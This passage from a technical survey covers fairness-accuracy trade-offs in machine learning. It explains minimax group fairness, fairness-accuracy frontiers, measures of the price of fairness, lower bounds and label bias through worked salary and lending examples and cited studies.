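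The theorem bounds how closely a method can match the target's gap in true positive rates. For every method, there is a distribution on which the expected difference between the method's gap and the target's gap is at least a constant times 1/√n, once n is large enough. The balancing method attains this rate up to a logarithmic factor and the error of the artificial data.

This score measures only how far a classifier's gap is from the target's gap, not how large the gap is or how accurate the classifier is. If the target has a gap of 5 points, a classifier with no gap is off by 5 points, even though it is fairer. A classifier with the same gap as the target scores perfectly, however many wrong decisions it makes. The 1/√n rate therefore does not measure how much accuracy is lost by requiring fairness, for either equal opportunity or equalized odds.

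## A second meaning of minimax, protecting the worst-off group

A lender can achieve equal error rates by making more mistakes about the group that is easier to predict. Some researchers prefer instead to make the error of the worst-off group as small as possible. They call this minimax fairness. Its worst case is the worst-off group within one population rather than the worst population.

### One prediction for two groups

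Suppose the company has no useful features and may not use the group label, so it must predict the same salary for everyone. Group A makes up 90% of the staff and earns 30 thousand on average. Group B makes up 10% and earns 34 thousand. Each group's risk is the squared distance from its own average:

| Shared prediction | Risk in A | Risk in B | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30.4 | 0.16 | 12.96 | 1.44 |
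| 31 | 1 | 9 | 1.80 |
| 32 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |

A prediction of 30.4 has the lowest average risk, as in the earlier example with these group sizes. A prediction of 32 has the lowest risk for the worst-off group, since moving towards either group's average makes the other group worse off. Compared with 30.4, it cuts B's risk by more than two thirds but raises the average risk from 1.44 to 4. All three predictions satisfy demographic parity, as any constant prediction does.

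A method can be minimax in one sense but not the other. One method adds 0.9 times the sample average of A to 0.1 times the sample average of B. If the noise has a known variance and the group averages can take any value, no method has a smaller worst-case error in learning the prediction with the lowest average risk. But with enough data its prediction approaches 30.4, which gives B a risk of 12.96, more than three times what is necessary. Another method ignores the data and always predicts 32. This is the best choice for the worst-off group in this company, but in a company with group averages of 50 and 54, its risk in B would be 484.

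### Minimax Pareto fairness

Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, treat each group's error as a separate objective. They consider only Pareto-optimal classifiers, where no group's error can be reduced without increasing another's, and describe these as doing "no unnecessary harm". Among them, they choose one whose largest group error is as small as possible.

The errors here include noise, which can make equality expensive. Suppose salaries vary more in group A, with a variance of 49, than in group B, with a variance of 25. The mean squared errors are then:

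| Shared prediction | Error in A | Error in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 65 | 25 | 40 |
| 30 | 49 | 41 | 8 |
| 29 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The minimax choice is 30, because no prediction brings A's error below 49. To equalize the errors, the company would have to predict 29, which is worse for both groups.

Martinez and colleagues prove that an equal-error classifier is never better for any group than the minimax classifier. If every group has the same error e, then e is the largest group error. The minimax classifier minimizes the largest group error, so its error for every group is at most e. A policymaker who insists on equality can still start from the minimax classifier and worsen the predictions for the better-off groups until the errors match.

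The same example shows a weakness of the criterion, which treats the group with the noisiest outcomes as the worst-off even if it is the majority. Here the company moves its prediction from 30.4 to A's average of 30, which raises B's error from about 38 to 41. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) responds to this kind of problem by comparing each group's error with that group's baseline and best achievable error, then maximizing the smallest relative improvement.

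### Finding the minimax classifier by reweighting

If the set of classifiers and the errors are both convex, every Pareto-optimal classifier minimises a weighted sum of the group errors for some set of weights. The problem is then to find the right weights. The algorithm of Martinez and colleagues, APStar, starts by training a classifier with any set of weights and recording its largest group error. In each round it:

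1. picks out the groups whose error is at least as large as the best worst-group error found so far;
2. moves the weights some of the way towards an even split among those groups;
3. retrains the classifier, and keeps it if its largest group error is a new minimum.

The steps get smaller until an improvement is found, when the algorithm may enlarge them again. In the first salary example, with steps of a half, a third and a quarter, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

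| Round | Weights on A, B | Prediction | Risk in A | Risk in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.900, 0.100 | 30.4 | 0.16 | 12.96 |
| 1 | 0.450, 0.550 | 32.2 | 4.84 | 3.24 |
| 2 | 0.633, 0.367 | 31.5 | 2.15 | 6.42 |
| 3 | 0.475, 0.525 | 32.1 | 4.41 | 3.61 |

The second round overshoots, so the algorithm keeps the prediction of 32.2 until the third round improves on it. APStar converged in the experiments, but Martinez and colleagues have no proof that it always does.

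One experiment predicts from clinical notes whether intensive care patients will die. It has eight groups, defined by age, ethnicity and whether the patient actually died, which make up between 0.4% and 57% of the data. The accuracies are:

| Method | All patients | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.5% | 19.0% |
| Sampling all groups equally | 79.4% | 66.8% |
| Minimax Pareto fairness | 76.2% | 72.6% |
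| The same, then equalized | 72.4% | 72.0% |

Equalizing the accuracies afterwards lowered overall accuracy by almost 4 points without improving the worst group's accuracy. It also requires group membership at prediction time, which the minimax classifier does not.

In a test on images of skin lesions, the groups were the seven diagnoses. Minimax training raised accuracy on the worst group from 2.6% to 56.9% but lowered overall accuracy from 78.5% to 64.7%. The gains were much smaller when the groups were demographic. On the Adult income data, logistic regression classified 80.5% of men correctly with ordinary training and 81.0% with the minimax method, a difference about as large as the variation between runs.

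### Minimax group fairness as a game

Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, pursue the same goal for regression and classification, with an algorithm that provably converges. They describe it as a game between a learner, who tries to minimize error, and a regulator, who puts weight on the groups with large errors. Each group's weight starts at its share of the population. In each round, the learner trains the model with the smallest weighted error, and the regulator multiplies each group's weight by exp(η · error), where η is a step size. If η = 1 and two groups have errors of 0.1 and 0.4, the second group's weight grows by 35% relative to the first's.

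The final predictor picks at random from the models trained in all the rounds. With K groups and errors between 0 and 1, its largest group error is within ε of the minimum after ln K/(2ε²) rounds. For two groups and ε = 0.01, that is about 3,500 rounds.

The guarantee assumes that the learner finds the exact minimum each time. This is realistic for least squares but not for the number of wrong decisions, where the learner has to minimise a smoother substitute. The guarantee also covers only the training data. On new data, the error of a group with n_s members can differ from its training error by an amount of order √(d ln(n_s)/n_s), where d measures the complexity of the models, so the smallest group limits how strong a guarantee can be for all groups.

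A second algorithm minimises the overall error while keeping every group's error below a chosen cap. This often raises the overall error much less than the full minimax solution does. In the first salary example, a cap of 9 on each group's risk allows a prediction of 31. B's risk falls by almost 4, and the average risk rises only from 1.44 to 1.80. But the proven number of rounds is far larger, about 250 billion for two groups and ε = 0.01, so the theorem is little help in estimating practical running times.

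Diana and colleagues compare the minimax model with a model that has equal errors across groups, using two datasets. For hourly bike rentals in Seoul, with the seasons as groups, the equal-error model has larger errors in winter and autumn and the same errors in spring and summer. On the COMPAS data, which record whether people arrested in Florida were arrested again, the groups are defined by race and sex. The minimax model's largest group error is about 0.325, and some groups have errors as low as 0.295. The equal-error model has errors of 0.38 to 0.39 in every group.

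Equality doesn't explain all of that difference. A predictor that may add mistakes group by group should be able to reach errors of about 0.325 for everyone, by the argument about worsening predictions for better-off groups. The algorithm and the type of model used for the comparison probably account for the rest. Both comparisons measure errors on the training data.

Minimizing the worst group's false positive rate is useless as the only goal, because a classifier that never predicts rearrest has no false positives. Capping that rate is more informative. On COMPAS, the model with the smallest overall error has a false positive rate of about 0.37 in the worst group. With the rate capped at 0.05, the overall error is 0.39, compared with 0.44 for always predicting no rearrest.

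### When ordinary training is already enough

In *When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?*, Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023) explain why the gains for demographic groups are often small. They prove that ordinary training already minimises the worst group's error if the features reveal which group a person belongs to and the models are flexible enough to use a different rule for each group.

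If such a model were not the best possible one for some group, the learner could improve its predictions for that group without changing the others. That would lower the overall error, which is impossible because ordinary training has already minimised it. In the salary example, a company whose features reveal the group would predict 30 for A and 34 for B, with no trade-off. The result also holds if training finds the best prediction for every combination of features and group membership adds no information about the outcome beyond what the features provide.

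The theorem is about errors on the training data, but Singh and colleagues found the same pattern on held-out data, for decision trees and other models. *OxonFair* (2024), which presents a software toolkit for fair classification, likewise describes minimax solutions as indistinguishable from those of ordinary training. Singh and colleagues also point out that the large gains in Martinez and colleagues' experiments occurred where the outcome helped define the groups. No feature reveals for certain whether a patient will die, so the first condition fails there.

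With three or more groups, several models may have the same worst-group error but different errors on the other groups. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) therefore minimises the largest group error first, then the second largest, and so on.

### The frontier between group errors

The minimax solution is one way to balance the groups. Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, describe all the reasonable ones. They define fairness as equal error for two groups, so their frontier differs from the earlier frontier between risk and demographic parity. One pair of group errors dominates another if neither group's error is larger, the gap between them is no larger, and at least one of these three quantities is smaller. The fairness-accuracy frontier is the set of achievable pairs that no other achievable pair dominates.

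The frontier includes the choices of people with different values. A utilitarian minimises the average error in the population. A Rawlsian (after the philosopher John Rawls) minimises the larger of the two group errors, as minimax fairness does. An egalitarian minimises the gap between the two. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 31% of subjects chose a more equal division of money even though it left everyone with less.

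The shape of the frontier depends on whether the inputs are group-balanced, meaning that each group has a smaller error than the other group under the predictor that is best for it. The salary example with equal noise is balanced, and its frontier runs from a prediction of 30 to one of 34. Moving along this frontier lowers one group's error only by raising the other's, so it never harms both groups for the sake of equality.

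Inputs are group-skewed if one group has the smaller error even under the other group's best predictor. In the example with variances of 49 and 25, B's error is smaller than A's at 30, the best prediction for A, as well as at 34, the best prediction for B. The frontier therefore runs from 34 to 29. From 30 to 29, both errors grow while the gap between them closes, so a Rawlsian would choose 30 to minimize the larger error and an egalitarian would choose 29 to make the errors equal.

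Equalizing the errors of two groups can greatly increase both. Liang and colleagues give an example of a yes-or-no score that is right for three quarters of one group and two thirds of the other. Following the score is best for both groups and gives errors of 1/4 and 1/3. The only way to equalize the errors is to ignore the score, which makes half of the decisions in each group wrong.

If the inputs include the group label, the worse-off group has its smallest possible error at every point on the frontier. The only choice is how much to worsen the other group's predictions. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024) develops statistical inference for such frontiers.

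### Learning a point on the frontier from limited data

Liang and colleagues assume that the population is known. Fallah and colleagues join the two meanings of minimax by asking how well any method can learn a chosen point on the frontier from a sample, in the worst case over distributions. In their model, each group has its own linear relationship between features and outcome, but a legal or other constraint requires a single linear predictor for both groups. A point on the frontier corresponds to a pair of weights, w_A and w_B, on the two groups' errors. This holds for the whole frontier if the inputs are balanced, as they always are in this model when the groups have equal noise.

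For a single shared salary prediction, the best choice is w_A · 30 + w_B · 34. With equal noise, the worst-group solution weights each group by one half, whatever the group averages are, which gives 32 here. A method that is minimax over distributions for these weights therefore also protects the worst-off group.

With features, the best shared coefficients also depend on how much the features vary in each group:

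β_w = ( w_A Σ_A + w_B Σ_B )⁻¹ ( w_A Σ_A β_A + w_B Σ_B β_B )

β_A and β_B are the groups' own best coefficients, and Σ_A and Σ_B are the matrices of average products of the features, which Fallah and colleagues call covariances. Suppose there is one feature, with a coefficient of 2 in A and 4 in B and an average square of 1 in A and 4 in B. With equal weights, the best shared coefficient is 3.6 instead of 3, because an error in the coefficient does more damage where the feature varies more.

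Suppose first that the covariances are known, for instance because a lender has the application files of many people but repayment records for only a few. The best method estimates β_A and β_B by least squares and puts them into the formula. Fallah and colleagues prove that no method has a smaller worst-case error, using the same kind of argument as Mourtada's for ordinary regression. For a single shared prediction, the expected increase in the weighted error is exactly

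w_A² σ_A²/n_A + w_B² σ_B²/n_B

where n_A and n_B are the numbers sampled and σ_A² and σ_B² the noise variances. The distance between the groups' averages does not appear. Groups that differ more have a worse best compromise, but it is no harder to learn.

If the covariances are unknown, the natural method is least squares on the sample with the chosen group weights. Its error has a second part, which Fallah and colleagues call bias. With d features of comparable variance in both groups, this part is of order

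w_A² w_B² · d · ( 1/n_A + 1/n_B ) · ‖β_A − β_B‖²

In the example with one feature, suppose a sample puts B's average square at 3 instead of 4. Even if the company knew the coefficients 2 and 4 exactly, it would choose 3.5 instead of 3.6. If the coefficients were 2 and 12, it would choose 9.5 instead of 10. The gap between the coefficients is five times as large, so the choice is off by five times as much, and the squared error this adds is 25 times as large. For normally distributed features, no method can reduce this added error by more than a constant factor.

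### Dividing a sampling budget

How many people should the company sample from each group? With known covariances and a single prediction, the error is smallest when

n_A / n_B = w_A σ_A / ( w_B σ_B )

so a group needs more data if it counts for more or has noisier outcomes. With features, it also needs more if its features vary more. For a noise variance of 25 in both groups, the expected increase in weighted error is:

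| Sampled from A, B | Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 450, 50 | 0.050 | 0.139 |
| 250, 250 | 0.082 | 0.050 |
| 5,000, 50 | 0.009 | 0.126 |
| Unlimited, 50 | 0.005 | 0.125 |

A random sample of 500 staff, with about 450 from A and 50 from B, is ideal for minimising the average error, but almost three times as inaccurate as an even split for protecting the worst-off group. Adding people from A alone soon stops improving accuracy, because it doesn't reduce the error in B's average. With equal weights, 100 people from each group give the same accuracy as 50 from B and unlimited data on A.

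When the covariances are unknown, there is another reason to split the sample evenly. The bias dominates when the groups differ greatly, and it is smallest at n_A = n_B if the two groups' features have similarly light tails. In simulations by Fallah and colleagues, the best split started close to the groups' weights and moved towards an even split as the difference between the coefficients grew. With known covariances, the best share for one group was about 71%, close to the predicted 73%.

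A small increase in the weighted risk can result from larger, partly offsetting changes in the groups' risks. With 50 people from each group and equal weights, the shared prediction has a standard error of 0.5 thousand. If the prediction is 32.5 instead of 32, the weighted risk rises by only 0.25, but A's risk rises by 2.25 and B's falls by 1.75. A prediction of 31.5 is equally likely and swaps the changes for A and B.

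The right weights for the worst-off group are usually unknown in advance because they depend on the noise and the features. Fallah and colleagues therefore also bound the error along the whole frontier at once, so the company can compare fitted models before choosing its weights. With high probability, the pair of group errors at every weight is within order √(d/n_A) + √(d/n_B) of the intended pair. This bound shrinks more slowly than the increase in weighted error because it also covers gains and losses that cancel in the weighted sum.

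## Other ways to put a number on the cost of fairness

In the company with two equally large groups, full parity raises the mean squared error from 25 to 29 squared thousands. Chzhen and Schreuder's price of fairness is this increase, 4. Other measures express the loss as a percentage, bound the total error instead of the increase, or estimate the loss on a single data set. Most of them leave out the error from learning on a limited sample.

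### Relative loss of total utility

The phrase "price of fairness" had an earlier meaning in operations research. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, study a planner who divides resources among several parties. They define

price of fairness = (highest total utility − total utility of the fair division) / highest total utility

Suppose two clinics share a budget, and each can reach a utility of at most 1. One plan gives the first clinic 1 and the second 0.5, for a total of 1.5, the highest possible. A second plan gives the first clinic 0 and the second 1. If the planner follows the first plan two thirds of the time and the second plan one third of the time, each clinic gets 2/3 on average. The total falls to about 1.33, so the price of fairness is 1/9, or about 11%.

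No two-party problem is worse than this one if both parties have the same maximum utility, the planner can mix plans, and a fair division is one that makes the smallest utility as large as possible. For n parties the bound is 1 − 4n/(n + 1)², which is 67% for ten parties and 96% for a hundred. These are also worst-case results, but the worst case is over the sets of utilities that might be achievable. The planner knows the actual set and does not have to learn it from a sample.

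A percentage depends on where utility starts from zero, which makes it harder to compare across applications than it seems. In the salary company, full parity increases the mean squared error by 16% and its root by about 8%. If utility is instead the improvement over predicting 32 thousand for everyone, and predictions within each group have a standard deviation of 4 thousand, f* reduces the mean squared error by 20 and the fair optimum reduces it by 16, a 20% loss of utility. The percentage increase in the risk R is undefined because f* has zero risk.

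### The cost in a known population

Menon and Williamson (2017, published 2018), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, derive the best trade-off for yes-or-no decisions when the population is fully known. They first express unfairness in terms of the error made when guessing a person's group from the decision. If a lender accepts 70% of group B and 30% of group A, guessing that accepted applicants belong to B and refused ones to A is wrong for 30% of each group. This error grows as the acceptance rates get closer. The aim is therefore a decision rule that predicts repayment well, for accuracy, but group membership badly, for fairness.

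The best classifier compares each applicant's probability of repaying with a threshold that depends on the applicant's features. For a limit on the gap in acceptance rates, when B has the higher rate, the rule is

accept if η(x) > ½ − t·Δ(x)/2

where η(x) is the probability of repaying and Δ(x) is the signed group probability, which is positive for people who resemble group A. If the features include the group label, this reduces to one threshold for each group, as in the work of Zeng and colleagues.

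Overturning a decision about an applicant adds |2η(x) − 1| to the expected number of mistakes. Parity therefore costs little if the applicants whose features reveal most about their group are also those whose repayment is hardest to predict. Menon and Williamson call the relevant quantity the alignment between the two probabilities. Consider two lenders, each with four equally common types of applicant and two equally large groups:

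| Probability of repaying | First lender: share in group B | Second lender: share in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 90% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 50% |

Without a fairness requirement, both lenders accept the top two types, are wrong 25% of the time, and accept 70% of B and 30% of A. The second lender can reach parity by also refusing the applicants at 0.6, which raises its error to 30%. To reach parity, the first lender has to refuse the applicants at 0.6, accept those at 0.4 and refuse two thirds of those at 0.9. This raises its error to 48.3%, hardly better than the 50% it would get by refusing everyone.

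The initial disparity of 40 percentage points therefore does not determine how much removing it increases the error. The comparison also changes if the lenders may use the group label and group membership adds no information about repayment within a type. Each lender can then reach parity with an error of 29% by changing decisions only about applicants at 0.4 and 0.6.

Calculating these costs requires knowing both probabilities for every combination of features. Menon and Williamson suggest training a separate model for each probability and combining the two. Their cost does not include those models' errors, so it does not depend on how much data the lender has.

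### Bounds from differences between groups

Some lower bounds need no features at all. Zhao and Gordon (2022), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, use only the groups' base rates, meaning the shares p_A and p_B with a positive outcome. Within a group, the acceptance rate can differ from the base rate by at most the error rate, because every unit of difference requires a wrong decision. If both groups have the same acceptance rate, then

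error in A + error in B ≥ |p_A − p_B|

If the acceptance rates may differ by G, the right-hand side falls by G.

The bound is exact when outcomes are perfectly predictable. If two groups have base rates of 40% and 60%, a lender that knows who will repay can accept 50% of each group and be wrong about 10% of each. The bound is much weaker when outcomes are noisy. The first lender's base rates are 37% and 63%, so its average error under parity must be at least 13%, which is well below the 25% error it has even without a fairness requirement.

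Zhao extended the argument to regression in 2021, replacing the gap in base rates with the Wasserstein distance. Under demographic parity, the root mean squared errors of the two groups add up to at least the W2 distance between their outcome distributions. Salaries in the company's two groups have the same shape and are 4 thousand apart, so the two errors add up to at least 4 thousand. The mean squared error over both groups is then at least 4.

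This 4 equals U(f*), but it bounds the total error, which is 29, rather than the part above the noise. The advantage of Zhao's bound is that the company can estimate it from salary records alone, without a model of how salaries depend on features.

*The Pokémon Theorem* requires equal true and false positive rates, and its bound on the error is much stronger for that reason. Suppose that the base rates are 0.2 and 0.4, the overall rate is 0.3, and acceptance rates may differ by 0.05. Then

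error ≥ 0.3 × (1 − 0.05/0.2) = 0.225

A rule that accepts a quarter of the people who would repay and nobody else attains this bound. Its acceptance rates are 5% and 10%. It misses three quarters of the 30% who would repay, so its error is 22.5%. Refusing everyone would give an error of 30%. With the same numbers but no condition on error rates, Zhao and Gordon's argument gives an average error of at least 7.5%.

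The bound is valid only if the error rates are exactly equal. A companion result allows them to differ. In each group, the distance between the true and false positive rates is at most

( gap in acceptance rates + largest gap in error rates ) / |p_A − p_B|

In the example, exactly equal error rates limit this distance to 0.25. Allowing them to differ by 0.05 doubles the limit to 0.5.

These bounds all apply to total error, so they cannot show that a particular increase in error is due to fairness. When outcomes are noisy, the error may far exceed the bounds even without a fairness constraint.

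### Curves traced by trained models

A common experimental approach is to run a training method many times with different penalties on unfairness. The researcher measures each model's error and disparity on test data, plots them and joins the best points. This requires only a data set and a training method, and it works for any measure of fairness.

Each point shows, up to sampling error, that some model achieves that combination of error and disparity, but a better model may exist. In the earlier lending example with evenly spread repayment probabilities, the smallest possible error is 28.75% without a constraint and 30% under parity. Suppose a training method produces a model with 33% error without the constraint and one with 32% error under parity. Parity would then appear to improve accuracy by 1 percentage point, although it raises the smallest possible error by 1.25 points. A method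 that handled the constraint badly would make the increase in error look too large.

Test data add noise of a similar size. With 1,000 test cases, an error rate of 30% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, which is more than the increase in error being measured. If the two groups have 500 cases each, the difference in acceptance rates has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Choosing the model with the lowest test error at each level of disparity favours models that happened to do well on the test cases.

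*The Pokémon Theorem* tests three methods of learning features that hide group membership, each over a range of penalties. The data are Adult, COMPAS and Californian income records, where the groups' base rates differ by about 20, 13 and 9 percentage points respectively. Most of the resulting classifiers separated positive from negative outcomes far less well than the bound permits at their level of unfairness.

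Another procedure came much closer to the bound by using linear programming to set randomized thresholds for each group on an ordinary model's scores. Its decisions followed the bound up to the point where no rule with equal error rates could separate the outcomes any better. At that point, the harder-to-predict group had lost nothing in any of the 30 combinations of data set and random split. The shortfall of the other three methods therefore came largely from the methods themselves.

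### Estimates and tests on one data set

Statistical inference can separate sampling error from the trade-off itself. Fallah and colleagues describe two such approaches from 2024, both based on the frontier that relates group errors to the gap between those errors. Liu and Molinari's estimate of the frontier approaches the true one as the sample grows, and they derive the estimate's large-sample distribution. A company can use these results to test, for example, how far its current algorithm is from the fairest alternative.

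Auerbach and co-authors test whether a model could be made fairer without losing accuracy. This is similar to the question in US discrimination law of whether a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose. A positive result is evidence that the existing disparity is unnecessary, but a negative result is weaker evidence that it is necessary, since the test may miss a possible improvement when the sample is small.

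Both approaches concern the population behind one data set, whereas the minimax results of Fallah and colleagues cover a whole class of distributions.

*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) estimates the best possible trade-off without training a fair classifier. It uses soft labels, which give the probability that a person has a positive outcome, such as 0.45, instead of a yes or no. If a lender refuses an applicant with this label, the probability of a mistake is 0.45, and if it accepts, the probability is 0.55. The smallest possible error without a fairness constraint is the average of the smaller of these two probabilities over all applicants.

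When the gap in acceptance rates is limited, the best thresholds depend only on the groups' shares and the trade-off rate t. The method uses one part of the data to estimate the shares and thresholds, and the other part to average the expected mistakes and compare acceptance rates. Each value of t gives one point on the curve. The method searches for the right t by repeatedly halving an interval, but the printed routine discards the wrong half. When the gap is too large, it lowers t, which widens the gap further.

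The theorems give explicit sample sizes. Estimating the error to within 1 percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 860,000 soft labels in the second part of the data. The number needed in the first part depends strongly on the size of the smaller group. In the lending example, the theorem requires about 3,500 people to place group A's threshold within 0.01 if the groups are equally large and t is 0.1. If A makes up 10% of applicants, parity requires t = 0.036, and the number rises to about 284,000.

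These requirements are very conservative. Even all 25,000 examples in the simulation (20,000 training and 5,000 test) would guarantee the error only to within about 6 points, yet the average of 25,000 independent numbers between 0 and 1 has a standard error of at most 0.3 points. The guarantees also hold only for a value of t fixed in advance, while the search chooses t from the data. A fixed grid of values would avoid this problem.

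The soft labels are the harder requirement to meet. Sharma and colleagues could calculate them exactly only in the simulation. For a set of photographs, they averaged the answers of about 50 people per image. They used one division of the image classes as the outcome and another as the "group". No standard fairness data set has such labels, so for the Adult data set they used the predicted probabilities of a logistic regression.

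If those probabilities are wrong, so is the estimated limit. Suppose everyone has a 70% chance of repaying, but the model predicts 90%. The estimated minimum error is then 10%, while the true minimum is 30%.

In the experiments, averaged over five runs, the estimated curve lay below the curves of all competing methods except one, which also computes a lower bound. Even without a fairness constraint, several competitors had errors well above the estimated minimum. Fairness cannot explain that gap in the simulation, where the soft labels are exact.

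### The No-Free-Fairness limits

Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, presents three limits on how equal the costs of different groups can be. A cost can be any non-negative quantity, such as squared error. Let r be the average cost outside group b divided by the average cost inside it, so that r = 1 means equality. If m is the smallest cost that any rule can achieve in group b, and p is the group's population share, then

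average cost ≥ r·m if r ≤ 1

average cost ≥ r·(1 − p)·m if r > 1

The proof needs only that the cost in group b is at least m and that the overall cost is the weighted average of the two groups' costs.

The bound matters when one group is harder to predict. Suppose group A makes up 90% of the staff and its salaries have a noise variance of 49, compared with 25 for group B. A company that is allowed to use the group label can achieve an average error of 46.6. If the errors must be equal, the average is at least 49, because A's error cannot fall below 49 and B's must rise to match.

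Like the bounds from base rates, Than's theorem limits the total cost, not the increase caused by fairness. Than's conclusion that "any decision rule is either bad or unfair" whenever the best rule has a positive cost therefore does not follow. For example, if the noise variance is 25 in both groups, f* has an error of 25 in each. The errors are equal and no rule has a smaller average, so there is no trade-off.

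It also does not cover demographic parity. Than suggests that one can express parity by counting each acceptance as a cost, but refusing everyone would then have zero cost, which violates the condition that the smallest cost be positive.

The second limit concerns learning from n examples when a perfect rule exists. Than divides the population outside group b into at least 2n equally likely cells and gives each cell a random outcome. A sample of n examples leaves at least half of the cells unseen, and any method is wrong half of the time on those. Its expected error outside group b is therefore at least ¼. Than divides this error by the larger of the error inside group b and a chosen floor c. The divisor is at most 1, so the expected ratio is also at least ¼.

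A floor of ¼ does not rule out equality, which corresponds to a ratio of 1. Tossing a coin for everyone gives an error of ½ in both groups and a ratio of 1 when c is at most ½.

Than also argues that strict relative fairness can require exponentially many examples, because the worst-case error is at least (1 − p)·c/4 and a demanding choice of c shrinks slowly with n. But the same construction implies a worst-case error of at least (1 − p)/4 for any c. For a group with a 20% share, this bound is 20% at every sample size, even without a fairness requirement. The minimax results for regression and classification avoid this difficulty by restricting the class of distributions.

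The third limit replaces m with the smallest risk within a chosen family of models. If a linear model cannot fit one group well, the risk for that group stays high however much data there is. A richer family can remove the part of the risk caused by this poor fit.

Than prefers ratios because the same difference can matter more when error rates are low. Error rates of 51% and 50% are nearly equal in relative terms, while 2% is twice 1%. Than's ratio compares two groups under one predictor, so it is unrelated to α, which compares a predictor's unfairness with that of f*.

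The two measures can disagree completely. With a noise variance of 25 in both groups of the salary company, f* has a cost ratio of 1, so it is perfectly fair by Than's measure, but it keeps all of its unfairness as measured by α. If group A makes up 90% of the staff and the groups are weighted by their shares, the fair optimum has α = 0, but its mean squared error is 25.16 in A and 37.96 in B, so B's cost is about one and a half times A's.

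### The measures compared

"Every distribution" in the table means that a bound holds for each distribution with the stated characteristics.

| Measure | Reference point | Fairness notion | Do finite samples count? | Worst case or one data set | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regression bound, Chzhen and Schreuder | f* | Share α of the unfairness of f* | Yes | Worst case, for a given U(f*) | Squared outcome units |
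| Fairness-aware excess risk, Zeng and colleagues | Best δ-fair classifier | Gap in acceptance rates | Yes | Worst case | Error rate, with a charge for disparity |
| Weighted group risk, Fallah and colleagues | Best shared predictor for chosen weights | Balance between group errors | Yes | Worst case | Squared outcome units |
| Price-of-fairness ratio, Bertsimas and co-authors | Highest total utility | Largest possible minimum utility, among others | No | One known problem, or worst case over problems | Percentage |
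| Population cost, Menon and Williamson | Best unconstrained classifier | Gap in acceptance rates | No | One known population | Error rate |
| Base-rate bound, Zhao and Gordon | Zero error | Demographic parity | No | Every distribution with the given base rates | Error rate |
| Regression bound, Zhao | Zero error | Demographic parity | No | Every distribution with the given outcome distributions | Outcome units |
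| Equal-error-rate bound, *The Pokémon Theorem* | Zero error | Equal true and false positive rates | No | Every distribution with the given base rates | Error rate |
| Curves from trained models | Other trained models | Any | Yes, mixed with the method's own limits | One data set | Any |
| Frontier estimate, Liu and Molinari | Estimated frontier | Gap between group errors | Yes, for large samples | One data set | Units of the error |
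| Improvement test, Auerbach and co-authors | Existing model | Chosen measure of disparity | Yes | One data set | Test result |
| Soft-label estimate, Sharma and colleagues | Best unconstrained classifier | Gap in acceptance or true positive rates | Yes | One data set | Error rate |
| Cost bound, Than | Zero cost | Ratio of group costs | No | Every distribution with the given smallest group cost | Units of the cost |
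| Learning bound, Than | A perfect rule | Ratio of group errors, with a floor | Yes | Worst case | Ratio |

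## When lower measured accuracy is not a real loss

The price of 4 for full parity in the salary company is a loss only if the company's records show what people should be paid. The reasoning behind the price runs as follows:

1. f* is the best prediction of the recorded outcome.
2. The recorded outcome is what predictions should match.
3. Distance from f* is therefore a loss.

The first statement is true by definition, but the second is a claim about the world that no theorem supports. Suppose discrimination has lowered pay in group A by 2 thousand and raised it in group B by 2 thousand, and that both groups would otherwise average 32 thousand. Measured against what people should have been paid, f* has a squared error of 4 and the fair optimum f0* has none, so the "price" of 4 is the error that f0* corrects.

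If the company has instead underpaid group A by 4 thousand and paid group B correctly, both groups should average 34 thousand. Against this standard, f* has an error of 8 and f0* has an error of 4. Raising f*'s predictions by 4 thousand for group A alone would give no error, even though it has twice the risk of f0* on the recorded data. Biased records can therefore also change which fair predictor is best.

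The records may also exaggerate a real difference. If the overall average is correct but the true gap is smaller than the recorded 4 thousand, the errors are:

| True gap | Error of f* | Error with the gap halved | Error under parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

Parity beats f* if the true gap is less than half the recorded one.

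### Experiments with two sets of labels

Researchers call errors of this kind label bias. Real data sets seldom include both correct and biased outcomes, so Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, simulated them. They generated some data from scratch and took the rest from the COMPAS records, treating the recorded rearrests as correct and removing cases until both groups had the same rearrest rate. They then corrupted the labels differently depending on group, trained classifiers on the corrupted labels, and scored the classifiers against both the original and the corrupted labels.

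The classifiers with more equal selection rates were sometimes less accurate when measured against the corrupted labels, but they were more accurate than ordinarily trained classifiers when measured against the correct labels. Their advantage grew as label bias increased.

This result depends on the groups starting with equal rates. On COMPAS data without the removals, enforcing fairness at first lowered accuracy on the correct labels and helped only once the label bias was large, much as in the salary table. Wick and colleagues admit that assuming a fair truth seems to beg the question, but answer that fairness doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a random classifier is also fair. The NeurIPS 2019 reviewers accepted the paper for its ideas but found its experimental validation lacking.

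A second experiment left some of the protected group's positive examples out of the training sample. Two methods that enforced fairness on this sample overcorrected, including one that reweighted the training examples. *How to be fair?* (2024) disputes this result and finds that reweighting corrects selection bias but fails against label bias.

In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) used a real data set with two labels for each of 856 pupils, one based on people's guesses about how the pupil would do at school and the other on the actual result. They trained ten fairness methods on the guesses. Fairness and accuracy conflicted when the methods were scored against the guesses, but tended to improve together when they were scored against the actual results. The data set is small, and its "biased" labels are guesses made for research, so these results are weak evidence about the size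 of the bias in company or court records.

### Which constraints recover the best classifier

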